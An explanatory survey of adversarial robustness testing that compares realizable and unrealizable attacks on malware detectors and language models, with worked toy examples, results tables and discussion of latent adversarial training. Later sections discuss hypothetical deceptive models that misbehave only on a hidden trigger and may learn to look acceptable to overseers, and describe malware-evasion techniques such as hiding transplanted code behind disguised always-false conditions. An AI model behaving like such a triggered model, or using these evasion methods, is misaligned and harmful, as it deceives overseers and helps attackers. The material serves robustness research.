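# Unrealizable feature-space and latent-space attacks as worst-case robustness tests

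## Real objects, feature vectors and attacks that match no real input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it. In the standard example, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values in a photograph of a Persian cat. A person still sees the cat, but the image classifier outputs "lionfish". Researchers also run such attacks against malware detectors, botnet detectors, text classifiers and large language models. An attacker can edit the real object (the program file, the network traffic, the prompt) and submit the result. A researcher can instead edit the numbers that the model computes from the object. This is much easier, but the edited numbers may match no file or prompt that anyone could submit. Researchers disagree about what these unrealizable attacks measure. Some think they give a useful upper bound on how vulnerable a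 model is. Others think they expose a weakness that no real attacker can use, and that training a model to resist them wastes effort or accuracy.

### From a file to a decision

Machine-learning models mostly take numbers as input, so a malware detector needs a step that turns a file into numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions for this step that later malware papers follow. The problem space Z is the set of real objects an attacker can submit. A feature map φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z) of n numbers, and the feature space is the set of such vectors. The classifier computes a score from x and compares it with a threshold, so two files with the same vector always get the same verdict, however different they are.

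The detector that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released with *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files, is a typical real case. Its feature map turns a file into 2,568 numbers. These include the file size, a histogram of byte values, entries from the file's headers, matches for 76 strings or string patterns, and 88 numbers that record the file parser's errors and warnings. A model made of many decision trees then scores the vector. It caught 94.48% of the malicious test files at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

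Suppose a toy malware detector has two features. The first, x1, counts suspicious system calls, which the malware needs in order to work. The second, x2, counts harmless strings, which anyone can add to a file. The detector flags a file when its score, 2·x1 − 0.5·x2, is above 0. Malware with three suspicious calls and no harmless strings sits at (3, 0) and scores 6. The negative weight on x2 copies a weakness of real detectors. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear models and simple neural networks on Android features add up the evidence, so enough benign-looking content can cancel the malicious part.

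### Why nobody can run the feature map backwards

A feature-space attack produces a vector. To use it, an attacker would have to turn that vector back into a working file, which is usually impossible for software. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it has several causes.

Many files can share the same feature vector. Herzog and colleagues describe Android detectors that keep a fixed list of 10,000 strings and ignore the rest. On their dataset, such a list covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. Two apps that differ only in strings outside the list get identical vectors. Other detectors assign every string to one of a fixed number of bins, so unrelated strings can fall into the same bin.

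Other vectors correspond to no file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from PDFs. Adding an object to a document makes the file larger, so an attacker may be unable to switch on the feature for that object and reduce the file size at the same time. An attack that treats the two features as independent can make both changes.

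Even where a suitable file exists, building it is hard. In *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, Park and Yener (2020) note that changing one byte in the code section can break a program. There are also several ways to insert a given byte sequence, and some of them break the program. Insertions also affect features the attacker did not mean to change. A new system call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which may register as features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. The finished file therefore has a different feature vector from the one the attacker intended, and the attacker generally cannot compute the difference in advance.

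The last obstacle is that the map has no useful gradient. A gradient gives, for each input number, the direction in which a small change would move the score. Gradient attacks need smooth changes, but a call in a program is either present or absent. These obstacles mostly don't arise with images. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that an image is already an array of pixel values, so an altered array within the permitted range is an altered picture. Attack methods developed on images could therefore ignore the gap between object and vector.

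### The reachable set and the perturbation set

What matters to a real attacker is the reachable set R(z): all feature vectors obtainable by changing the object z while keeping its function. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, express the same idea as an ordering of programs. Program P comes before P′ if the attacker's available transformations can turn P into P′. R(z) then consists of the vectors φ(z′) for every working z′ that comes after z. (An attack that ends in such an object is realizable, though Pierazzi and colleagues also require that the object look plausible and survive preprocessing.)

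For malware, this set is uneven because features are easier to add than to remove. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, explains that switching a feature from 0 to 1 means adding some code, while switching it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware depends on. The set may also vary in only a few features. For Bodmas, a dataset of Windows programs, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports that an attacker can change 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the file, and assumes that the attacker can only increase them. In the toy detector, if the attacker can only add strings, R(z) is the row of points (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) and so on.

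Nobody can write down R(z) for a real program in this way. Researchers therefore choose a perturbation set S(x), the vectors around x that a test or training method lets the simulated attacker use. They usually choose a norm ball, which contains all vectors within a distance ε of x, where ε is the attack budget. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the two-dimensional shapes in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. The ball is a diamond if distance is the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), a circle if it is straight-line distance (L2), and a square if it is the largest absolute change (L∞).

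The square with ε = 1 around the toy malware covers x1 from 2 to 4 and x2 from −1 to 1. It includes the point (2, 0), which scores 4. Some file may well have that vector, but no working version of this malware does, because the malware needs all three calls. The square also includes (2.5, 0.5), which no file can have as its vector because calls come in whole numbers.

Restricting changes to a small ball around the input makes sense for pictures because people won't notice a small change. Gimenez and colleagues point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Distance can also be a misleading measure of whether a change breaks the malware. Tong and colleagues observe that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which moves the malware far in feature space without affecting how it works, while deleting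 a single JavaScript tag moves it very little but may disable it.

Researchers can shape S(x) to fit the domain better. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses yes-or-no features and lets the simulated attacker add features but never remove them. With three features, a program at [1, 0, 0] can stay there or move to [1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1] or [1, 1, 1]. If k of the m features are already present, the set has 2^(m−k) members. This matches real attacks in that adding features is easier than removing them, but the set still includes every combination of additions, some of which side effects may make impossible.

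### Searching the set and covering it

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search a perturbation set. It starts at x, or at a random point in S(x), and computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the new point lies outside S(x), the algorithm projects it, replacing it with the nearest point inside, and then repeats the process. On the toy malware, with the square of radius 1 and a step of 0.5, the loss rises as the score falls, so each step lowers x1 and raises x2. The first step reaches (2.5, 0.5), with a score of 4.75, and the second reaches (2, 1), with a score of 3.5. A third step would go to (1.5, 1.5), and the projection puts it back at (2, 1). The search has found the worst point in the square without checking whether a file could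 have that vector.

Adversarial training, or hardening, puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem, here with θ for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

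The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the worst points the attack found do less harm. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of examples and then updating the model on the attacked versions. Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted this scheme to malware by rounding the search's fractional values to 0 or 1 and restoring any original features the search had removed. They attack only the malicious examples, since the writer of a harmless program does not want a detector to flag it.

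A search can prove that S(x) contains a misclassified point by finding one, but a search that finds none proves very little. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and repeatedly reached similar loss values, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not do much better. They acknowledge that the ball could still contain an isolated point with higher loss.

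A certificate closes this gap by proving that no point in S(x) changes the decision. Li and colleagues describe the task as finding the smallest margin in the ball between the score of the correct class and that of any other class. If a lower bound on that margin is positive, the decision is safe throughout the ball. For the toy detector, the calculation is exact. The lowest score in a square of radius ε is at the corner (3 − ε, ε), where it equals 6 − 2.5·ε, so the detector flags every point of the square as long as ε is below 2.4. For neural networks, the exact problem is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large models. Faster methods compute a conservative bound instead, and when they fail to certify an example, the cause may be a real weakness or just a loose bound.

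A certificate can cover more feature vectors than any attack could try. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who inserts content under the branch of a PDF that holds its pages. The insertion can switch on up to 1,195 yes-or-no features, which allows 2^1,195 different vectors. Chen and colleagues pass ranges of values through the network and bound the output for all these vectors at once. They report the share of test files that withstand known attacks separately from the share they can prove robust. They acknowledge that their set of vectors over-approximates what an attacker can do.

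A robustness proof can cover the whole reachable set instead of only a ball. Gimenez and colleagues show that if the attacker's transformations can only raise feature values, and the detector's score never falls when a feature value rises, then no transformation can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one, however large the change. This guarantee does not apply to the toy detector, because its score falls as x2 grows.

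### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Language models have the same two levels. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each later layer computes further vectors, called activations. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) splits the model into two functions, one from tokens to vectors and another from those vectors to the prediction of the next token, so that an attack can perturb the vectors in between. Pierazzi and colleagues' definition of a feature map explicitly includes vectors that a network computes internally, so prompts form the problem space and embeddings or activations serve as the feature vectors.

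A user can change only tokens. One common perturbation set contains every suffix of a fixed length that an attacker might append to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 10^94 possible values, and because tokens are discrete, gradient descent can't search them directly. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), this search takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, so the paper uses a norm ball around each token's embedding instead. Everything after the embedding step is differentiable, so projected gradient descent can search the ball directly. The same method works on activations deeper in the network. One recipe for latent adversarial training (hardening a model against perturbed activations), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), uses an L2 ball of radius 6 at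 the embedding layer and three later layers, and searches it with 16 gradient steps.

Almost no point in such a ball corresponds to text, because the vocabulary supplies finitely many points and the ball contains infinitely many. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) optimized all the embeddings of an attack string at once, with no limit on distance, and the resulting vectors matched no words.

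Many-to-one collisions, which cause much of the trouble with malware features, hardly arise in language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about how a model is initialized and trained, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovered the exact prompt from the activations it produced. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that activation space still has empty regions, which it calls holes. The possible prompts produce only a countable set of points in that space, and no prompt produces any other point. The paper's theorems concern exact matches, however. A prompt with quite different activations can still draw the same harmful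 answer from the model, so an activation that no prompt produces may still represent a behavior that some prompt does produce.

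## The case for treating unrealizable attacks as an upper bound

Defenders of unrealizable attacks accept that most of the vectors these attacks find match no file or prompt. They care whether the test covers every vector that a real attacker could produce. If it does, a model that withstands every vector the test covers also withstands all real attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

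### The containment inequality

Take an object z with feature vector x = φ(z), and suppose that containment holds, so that R(z) lies inside S(x). Then for any model parameters θ and correct label y:

max over x′ in R(z) of L(θ, x′, y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

The maximum on the right is taken over every vector included on the left, plus some others, so it can't be smaller. The inequality still holds after averaging over a test set, and it holds for error counts as well as losses. If a model is right at every point of the perturbation set for 90% of its test examples, real attackers can make it fail on at most the other 10%.

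In the toy detector from earlier, the malware sits at (3, 0) and the score is 2·x1 − 0.5·x2. Suppose a limit on file size lets the attacker add at most two harmless strings. The reachable set is then (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2), and the lowest real score is 5. A square of radius 2 contains all three points, and its lowest score is 1, at the corner (1, 2). The detector therefore flags the whole square, and the defender knows it is safe without ever working out that the malware needs its three suspicious calls. A square of radius 3 also contains the reachable set, but its corner (0, 3) scores −1.5. The detector fails that test even though the real attacker still can't get below 5. Passing such a test is strong evidence of safety, while failing it may only mean that the set was too big. (Without the size limit, twelve strings bring the score down to 0, and no square of any size contains the reachable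 set.)

The inequality can also hold when S(x) misses part of R(z), as long as S(x) contains some point at least as bad as the worst point in R(z). In a language model, for example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse) may produce activations far outside a small ball around those of the original prompt. The ball still gives a valid bound if some perturbation inside it draws an equally harmful answer. Confirming this weaker condition takes evidence from real attacks, because it can't be determined from the shape of the ball.

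The right-hand side is also hard to measure. A gradient search can miss the worst point in S(x), so a real attack may do more damage than anything the search found. The search therefore only estimates an upper bound, and proving one requires a certificate.

### A lemma for malware detectors

Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning to defend Windows malware detectors in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*. Hardening a detector requires a steady supply of adversarial examples, and they knew of no method that could produce working adversarial malware fast enough to harden one on 20 million files. They argue that the examples don't have to be working malware, because an attacker's altered file must still run and do its damage, and a defender who ignores those constraints prepares for more than the attacker can do.

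They write Ω for the constraints on a modified file z′. It must keep its function, look plausible, survive preprocessing and come from transformations that the attacker actually has. They write Υ for the constraints on a modified vector x′ = x + δ, which can be as simple as a lower and an upper limit on δ. Their premise is that Ω is at least as strict as Υ. The detector outputs a probability that the file is malicious and passes the file as benign if that probability is below 0.5. Their Lemma 1 then runs as follows:

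If some file z′ satisfies Ω and the detector passes φ(z′) as benign, then some vector x′ satisfies Υ and the detector passes x′ as benign.

Given the premise, setting x′ = φ(z′) proves the lemma. Its contrapositive is the defender's guarantee that if no feature-space attack can fool a detector, no problem-space attack can either. The converse is false, because a feature-space attack may succeed where no working file could. It also follows from the lemma that the adversarial examples satisfying Ω, once mapped into feature space, form a subset of those satisfying Υ, so a detector robust to everything Υ allows is robust to everything Ω allows.

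In the terms used here, the vectors that satisfy Υ make up S(x), the vectors of files that satisfy Ω make up R(z), and the lemma's premise is that S(x) contains R(z). Because the lemma assumes containment, it can't be evidence for it. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the limits on δ. If each feature may take any value in its range, every attacker is covered. With a limit of 0.03 per feature, containment has to be checked, since padding a file with junk could move some features further than that.

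### Results on simulated attacks and real malware

Doan and colleagues hardened an ordinary feed-forward network and a Bayesian neural network, Adv-MalBayes, against projected gradient descent. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. In practice, Adv-MalBayes trains several sets of weights in parallel, with a term that pushes them apart, and averages their predictions. A vector that exploits a quirk in one set is then less likely to make the averaged prediction wrong.

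A second theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the Bayesian network's error rates on clean and attacked vectors. The bound shrinks as the network's predictions for the two versions of a vector become more confident and more alike, which training on attacked vectors encourages. However, the theorem covers only the vectors that the simulated attack generates, so extending it to real files still requires containment or something like it.

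Doan and colleagues simulated an attacker who could change each feature by no more than a set budget (an L∞ ball), and tested it on two datasets of Windows files. SOREL-20M has about 20 million samples. EMBER, a predecessor of EMBER2024, is smaller but meant to be harder for machine-learning detectors. The table gives the percentage of attacked malware that each hardened network still caught.

| Dataset and hardened network | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
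|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, ordinary | 95.38 | 93.31 | 89.92 | 47.74 | 17.34 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M, Adv-MalBayes | 95.52 | 94.20 | 90.53 | 62.86 | 25.42 | 23.10 |
| EMBER, ordinary | 86.88 | 82.44 | 79.48 | 64.00 | 51.32 | 42.77 |
| EMBER, Adv-MalBayes | 89.17 | 86.73 | 84.79 | 78.03 | 63.06 | 52.63 |

What these figures imply about real attackers depends almost entirely on the smallest budget at which containment holds. Suppose the search finds nearly all the weak points. If a ball of radius 0.03 is enough for containment, real attackers could evade Adv-MalBayes with at most about 6% of SOREL-20M malware. If containment needs a radius of 0.3, the bound rises to about 77%, which is still valid but nearly useless.

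The paper also shows how much measured robustness depends on how well the attack searches. Doan and colleagues attacked a hardened Bayesian network with projected gradient descent and with FGSM, a single-step gradient attack. At a budget of 0.3, the network caught 30.79% of malware under projected gradient descent and 92.20% under FGSM. Both attacks search the same ball, so FGSM probably misses most of the weak points, though Doan and colleagues present its result as a sign that robustness transfers to other attacks. Detection under FGSM even rises slightly, from 94.87% to 95.24%, when the budget grows from 0.05 to 0.1. True worst-case detection can't rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

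Doan and colleagues then tested the networks on two sets of real adversarial malware. They made Set A by adding a new section of 100,000 identical bytes to each of 7,137 malicious files, which doesn't change how the programs behave. Set B consisted of 1,001 samples that another group had released in 2021, made with a stronger method called the Greedy Attack. LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, caught 92.5% of Set A but only 11.2% of Set B. Of the hardened networks, the ordinary one caught 92.6% of Set A and 91.8% of Set B, and Adv-MalBayes caught 99.9% of both.

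The comparison with LightGBM exaggerates the benefit of hardening. Without hardening, the same feed-forward network caught 74.9% of Set B and the Bayesian one caught 83.1%, so hardening added about 17 percentage points to each. The rest of the gap to LightGBM comes from using a different kind of model. On Set A, hardening added 23 points for the feed-forward network and 27 for the Bayesian one. These are still large gains against attacks not used in training.

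Neither set is a strong test of the claimed guarantee, though. The paper's threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its weights and training data, but the test samples were fixed in advance. The padding in Set A was the same for every file, and Set B was older than the networks tested on it. An attacker who knew the hardened network could have kept modifying a file until it evaded detection, and nobody tried this. Doan and colleagues also did not show that their L∞ ball contains the reachable set, or even that the vectors in the two test sets lie inside it. So the 99.9% is evidence that hardening in feature space generalizes to some real attacks, but it doesn't follow from the corollary, which guarantees only the feature-space result at a budget large enough for the ball to contain the reachable set.

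### Testing beyond the expected load

Even without a proof of containment, an unusually severe test may be worth running. In his talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues for this by analogy with construction. Engineers may design a building to bear five times the load it would carry at full occupancy, and ideally they test it at that load, even though nobody expects the load ever to occur. Casper thinks language models can be tested in a similar way, with attacks that slightly perturb a model's activations or slightly change its weights by fine-tuning it on a few examples.

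Casper (2024), in *Can Generalized Adversarial Testing Enable More Rigorous LLM Safety Evals?*, makes the more general argument that when the stakes are high, developers should train and evaluate models under threats at least as strong as those in deployment, and preferably stronger. One reason is that red teams always miss some of a model's faults, and a harsher test might indicate how many are left. Latent-space attacks are also realizable when a model's weights are public or might be stolen, since anyone who has the weights can edit the activations.

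The analogy works best where containment holds. A model that is safe on a large ball is safe on every smaller ball inside it, just as a beam that bears five tons also bears one. Attacks on activations are less obviously a heavier load of the same kind, because they may affect the model differently from any prompt. If so, only experiments can show whether they predict the damage from prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reports that they can, and that the estimates tend to be conservative.

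An engineer also knows roughly what the ordinary load will be, so they can say that a test applies five times as much. No one has a comparable figure for how far an attack budget exceeds what real attackers can do. A developer who hardens a model against a ball of radius 6 in activation space might be adding a large safety margin or none.

### Inputs that the tester cannot construct

With enough time and skill, a malware tester could build any file that an attacker could. But some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, argue that an advanced AI might encounter an input in deployment that triggers a disastrous failure and that no tester could have written beforehand. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) works through a response that Paul Christiano had proposed.

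In one example, which comes from Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring contest. Nobody had found these factors when Hubinger wrote. The model can check a candidate pair with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to produce the trigger. Adversarial training on ordinary inputs would never catch this model, yet someone might publish the factors later. Hubinger also imagines a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No tester in 2019 could have written that input, and nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

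Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe a failing input instead of supplying one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input and sets two conditions on which ones to allow. It must be fairly easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists, and it must be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. The same conditions apply to a perturbation set in feature space, which must be large and smooth enough to search but not so large that every useful model fails somewhere in it.

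Hubinger would rather allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come up:

P(failure in deployment) ≈ max over descriptions α of [ P(input fits α) × P(failure, given that the input fits α) ]

If one input in a million contains the factors and the model fails on half of those, the product for this description is 0.5 in a million. This is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. It leaves out any failures the description doesn't cover, so unlike the maximum over S(x), it can't exceed the true risk. It equals the true risk only when the best description covers every failing input. In the comments, a reader made essentially this correction to a stricter condition Hubinger had stated.

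In Hubinger's scheme, the caution comes from the overseer, who estimates the two probabilities. In the simplest version, the overseer is a human who can consult the model, including about the model itself. Hubinger wants the overseer to start out uncertain, and to accept that a model is safe on some description only after seeing enough of its workings to know that any bad behavior would have shown up. A harmless model that nobody can understand therefore fails the test, just as the toy detector failed on the larger square. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends critically on transparency, and that it has little chance without methods for making a competitive model the overseer can verify.

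One reader raised another difficulty: the adversary has to come up with the triggering situation, while the model only has to recognize it, which is usually much easier. The same reader suggested a partial answer. A model waiting for a trigger must already contain some test for it, so an adversary who can read the model may find the test without being able to produce the trigger. This answer doesn't cover a model that would turn bad only after thinking longer or learning something new.

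Another reader worried that training against the overseer's judgment would teach the model to look acceptable, making bad behavior harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. The hope was to apply the check before the model became deceptive, and to use it to enforce some easily verified property that rules deception out. A third objection was that training makes failure less likely in the scenarios the adversary names, which may change what the deployed system does and therefore which scenarios the adversary should have named.

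If the evidence of a trigger is inside the model, an adversary might perturb the model's internal states directly. *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) connected relaxed adversarial training with perturbing a network's latent states. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to target failures that developers don't foresee, such as new jailbreaks and trojans (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off). The paper explicitly said that the threat it addressed was not an attacker with access to the latent states.

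The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations f(x) at one layer, so the rest of the network, g, outputs g(f(x) + δ). The network is trained to behave well despite the perturbation. Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage that some of these perturbed states correspond to no input, because the adversary can trigger a failure without finding the input that would normally cause it. They also expect failures to be easier to find in activation space, since a network's inner layers represent the concepts it uses in a more compressed form than raw text does. In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary would need to push the activations into the state that normally follows a successful check, which it could do without knowing the factors.

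The result then depends on how far the adversary may change the activations. With unlimited control over them, it could force a harmful output from almost any model, which would violate Christiano's second condition. Casper and colleagues limit the size of δ and also clip the activations to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the search out of regions irrelevant to the task. The activations produced by an unknown trigger may fall outside those limits.

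The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a version of relaxed adversarial training that searches over probability distributions instead of individual failing points. It models the activations at each layer with a distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), and works layer by layer to estimate how likely the output is to be catastrophic. The adversary picks the input distribution with the highest estimated risk and training then lowers that risk, which gives the same min-max structure as adversarial training on points.

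In one illustration, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and a separate feature with a 1-in-100 chance of being active drives each of them. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one unusual situation activated all 20 together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Containment can only make a test too strict, whereas an independence assumption can be wrong in either direction, so a low estimate doesn't rule out a high risk. In the center's experiments up to that point, the approach had not outperformed importance sampling, a standard method that estimates the probability of rare events by drawing more of the unusual inputs.

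## The case that unrealizable attacks mislead

Critics of unrealizable attacks accept the containment inequality, but they object that models seldom pass a test over a set large enough to contain every real attack. A developer may respond to a failure by reporting the model as vulnerable, replacing it with one that scores better, or retraining it until it passes, and each of these responses can be a mistake.

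### What a real edit does to the vector

Pierazzi and colleagues set the same four requirements for a realizable attack that Doan and colleagues use: the attacker must have a way to make the edit, and the edited object must keep its function, look plausible and survive preprocessing. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the object has to pass a set of tests. Preprocessing can defeat a simple edit. For example, one earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, and a defender could undo this by looking for permissions the app never uses. In a 2025 extended version of the paper, Pierazzi and colleagues replace the preprocessing requirement with a ban on leaving artifacts.

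Meeting these requirements usually adds side-effect features. If the attacker wants to move the vector x by δ, the finished file's vector is x + δ + η, where η is the change caused by side effects. Suppose the toy malware at (3, 0) can gain four harmless strings only by loading them through a library, and the detector counts the loading call as suspicious. The attacker aims for (3, 4), which scores 4, but gets (4, 4), which scores 6, the same as before the edit.

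Pierazzi and colleagues compare building a real file to the projection step in gradient descent. The search ends at a feature vector that no file has, and building the file moves it to one that a file does have. The inserted code's side effects may raise or lower the score, and the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack on Android malware detectors shows how much work a real edit takes. To give a malicious app a feature typical of harmless apps, they take the code with that feature from a harmless app, along with everything the code depends on. They paste it into the malware behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs, and disguise the condition to make this hard for program analysis to detect. Sometimes the dependencies look malicious enough to outweigh the benign feature, so they first test each piece of code in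 a minimal app and discard those that raise the malware score.

They also prove two theorems relating feature-space attacks to real ones. The first is that a real attack on a file can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that the real requirements imply. Doan and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a lemma, and both results assume containment.

The second theorem gives a condition under which a feature-space attack guarantees a real one. For every change δ that the constraints allow, the attacker must know a valid edit that produces exactly x + δ. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software generally doesn't. The condition is stricter than necessary, since an attacker needs only one evading vector that some edit can produce. A corollary covers attackers who can freely change only some features and can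 therefore limit the search to those.

### Attackers who play by other rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues question whether real attackers would stay within a norm ball. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses against small perturbations used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may move it anywhere within a norm ball. They looked for a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes imperceptible and could not find a convincing one. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Malware authors can write any program that delivers the payload, so they have no reason to start from a random file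 in the training data or to change only a few features.

A defense designed for an L∞ ball may give no protection against an attacker who isn't confined to it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ball of radius 0.3. They changed the background pixels as much as they liked while keeping the digit readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the model, and half of the successful attacks needed six tries or fewer.

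Evidence from security companies also suggests that attackers use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have used for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

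Real attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as a stack of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past every layer. An attack that fools a model may also fail to achieve what a real attacker wants. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) lists this as a recurring problem in the supposedly real-world cases it reviews, most of which come from a collection kept by the research organization MITRE.

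Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove attackers never use gradients. Defenders of these tests can also reply that it doesn't matter much how an attacker finds a weak point. A tester uses gradients because they are fast, but an attacker might find the same point by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. But the critics' main complaint is about weak points that no edit can reach, which this reply doesn't address.

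### False alarms

The toy detector's failure on the square of radius 3 was a false alarm. The corner (0, 3) scores −1.5, but an attacker who can add at most three harmless strings can't lower the score below 4.5. A developer who tested a thousand such files on this square would measure 0% robust accuracy, even though this attacker can't get any of them past the detector.

This can happen with real malware too. *Phantomware* (2026), which concerns synthetic training data for malware detectors, points out that a search limited to working malware may have no solution for a given file, in which case no algorithm can produce a version that evades detection.

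The harm comes from how the developer responds to the test result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, partly because the features are so correlated and constrained. It concludes that most defenses against these attacks are burdensome and bring little benefit.

Defenders of these tests can answer that a failed test should lead to further tests, and Pierazzi and colleagues recommend using feature-space attacks in this way. The feature-space search takes almost no time compared with editing code, so a tester can run it first and look for a real attack only if it succeeds. In the toy case, an analyst would see that (0, 3) requires removing all three suspicious calls, which the malware needs. When the search is repeated with x1 fixed at 3, the lowest score is 4.5, so the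 attack no longer succeeds.

This takes much more work when there are thousands of features. Someone who understands the malware has to judge each failure, and failing to find a real attack doesn't prove that none exists. The follow-up may take as much effort as the problem-space testing that the shortcut was supposed to replace.

### Wrong rankings

A developer may also use the test to choose between models. Suppose the alternative to the toy detector is a calls-only detector, which ignores strings and flags a file when 2·x1 − 3 is above 0, so it flags every file with two or more suspicious calls. In a square of radius ε around (3, 0), its lowest score is 3 − 2·ε, so it first fails at a radius of 1.5. The toy detector first fails at 2.4. At radius 2, the toy detector passes and the calls-only detector fails.

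The ranking reverses against an attacker who can add any number of strings. Added strings have no effect on the calls-only detector, but twelve of them defeat the original. No choice of radius puts the calls-only detector ahead, because the square always lets the simulated attacker remove calls that the real malware needs. Both detectors pass below 1.5, and both fail from 2.4 upward, including at radius 12, where the square first contains the twelve-string attack.

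Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android malware detector DREBIN, is a similar case. DREBIN adds up a weight for each feature, and Sec-SVM spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) measured how detection fell as a simulated attacker changed more features, and found Sec-SVM particularly robust.

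Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked both detectors with code taken from harmless apps. Every malicious app that their tools could modify without crashing evaded both. Sec-SVM forced them to add more features, but inserting the code took under 100 seconds in most cases, and the finished apps had similar overall statistics whichever detector they were built to evade. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM caught only 4,108. So against this attacker, Sec-SVM offered no protection to make up for the additional ordinary malware it missed. But this attacker knew everything about both detectors, and Sec-SVM might still slow down a less capable attacker.

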